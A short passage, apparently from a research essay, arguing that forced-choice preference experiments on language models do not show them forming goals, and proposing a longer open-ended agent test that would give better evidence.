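None of these experiments shows a language model forming a goal from its preferences. The researchers supplied the outcomes, so the models did not have to imagine any, and choosing "A" or "B" did not commit a model to pursuing either outcome. The fitted utilities summarise a model's choices, which could come from patterns in human writing without any critic that learned from the model's own rewards. Researchers could test this more directly by measuring an agent's preferences, then letting it work for a long time without an assigned task. There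 would be much better evidence that it forms goals from its preferences if it proposed states the researchers had never mentioned, and its measured preferences predicted which ones it kept pursuing when progress became difficult.
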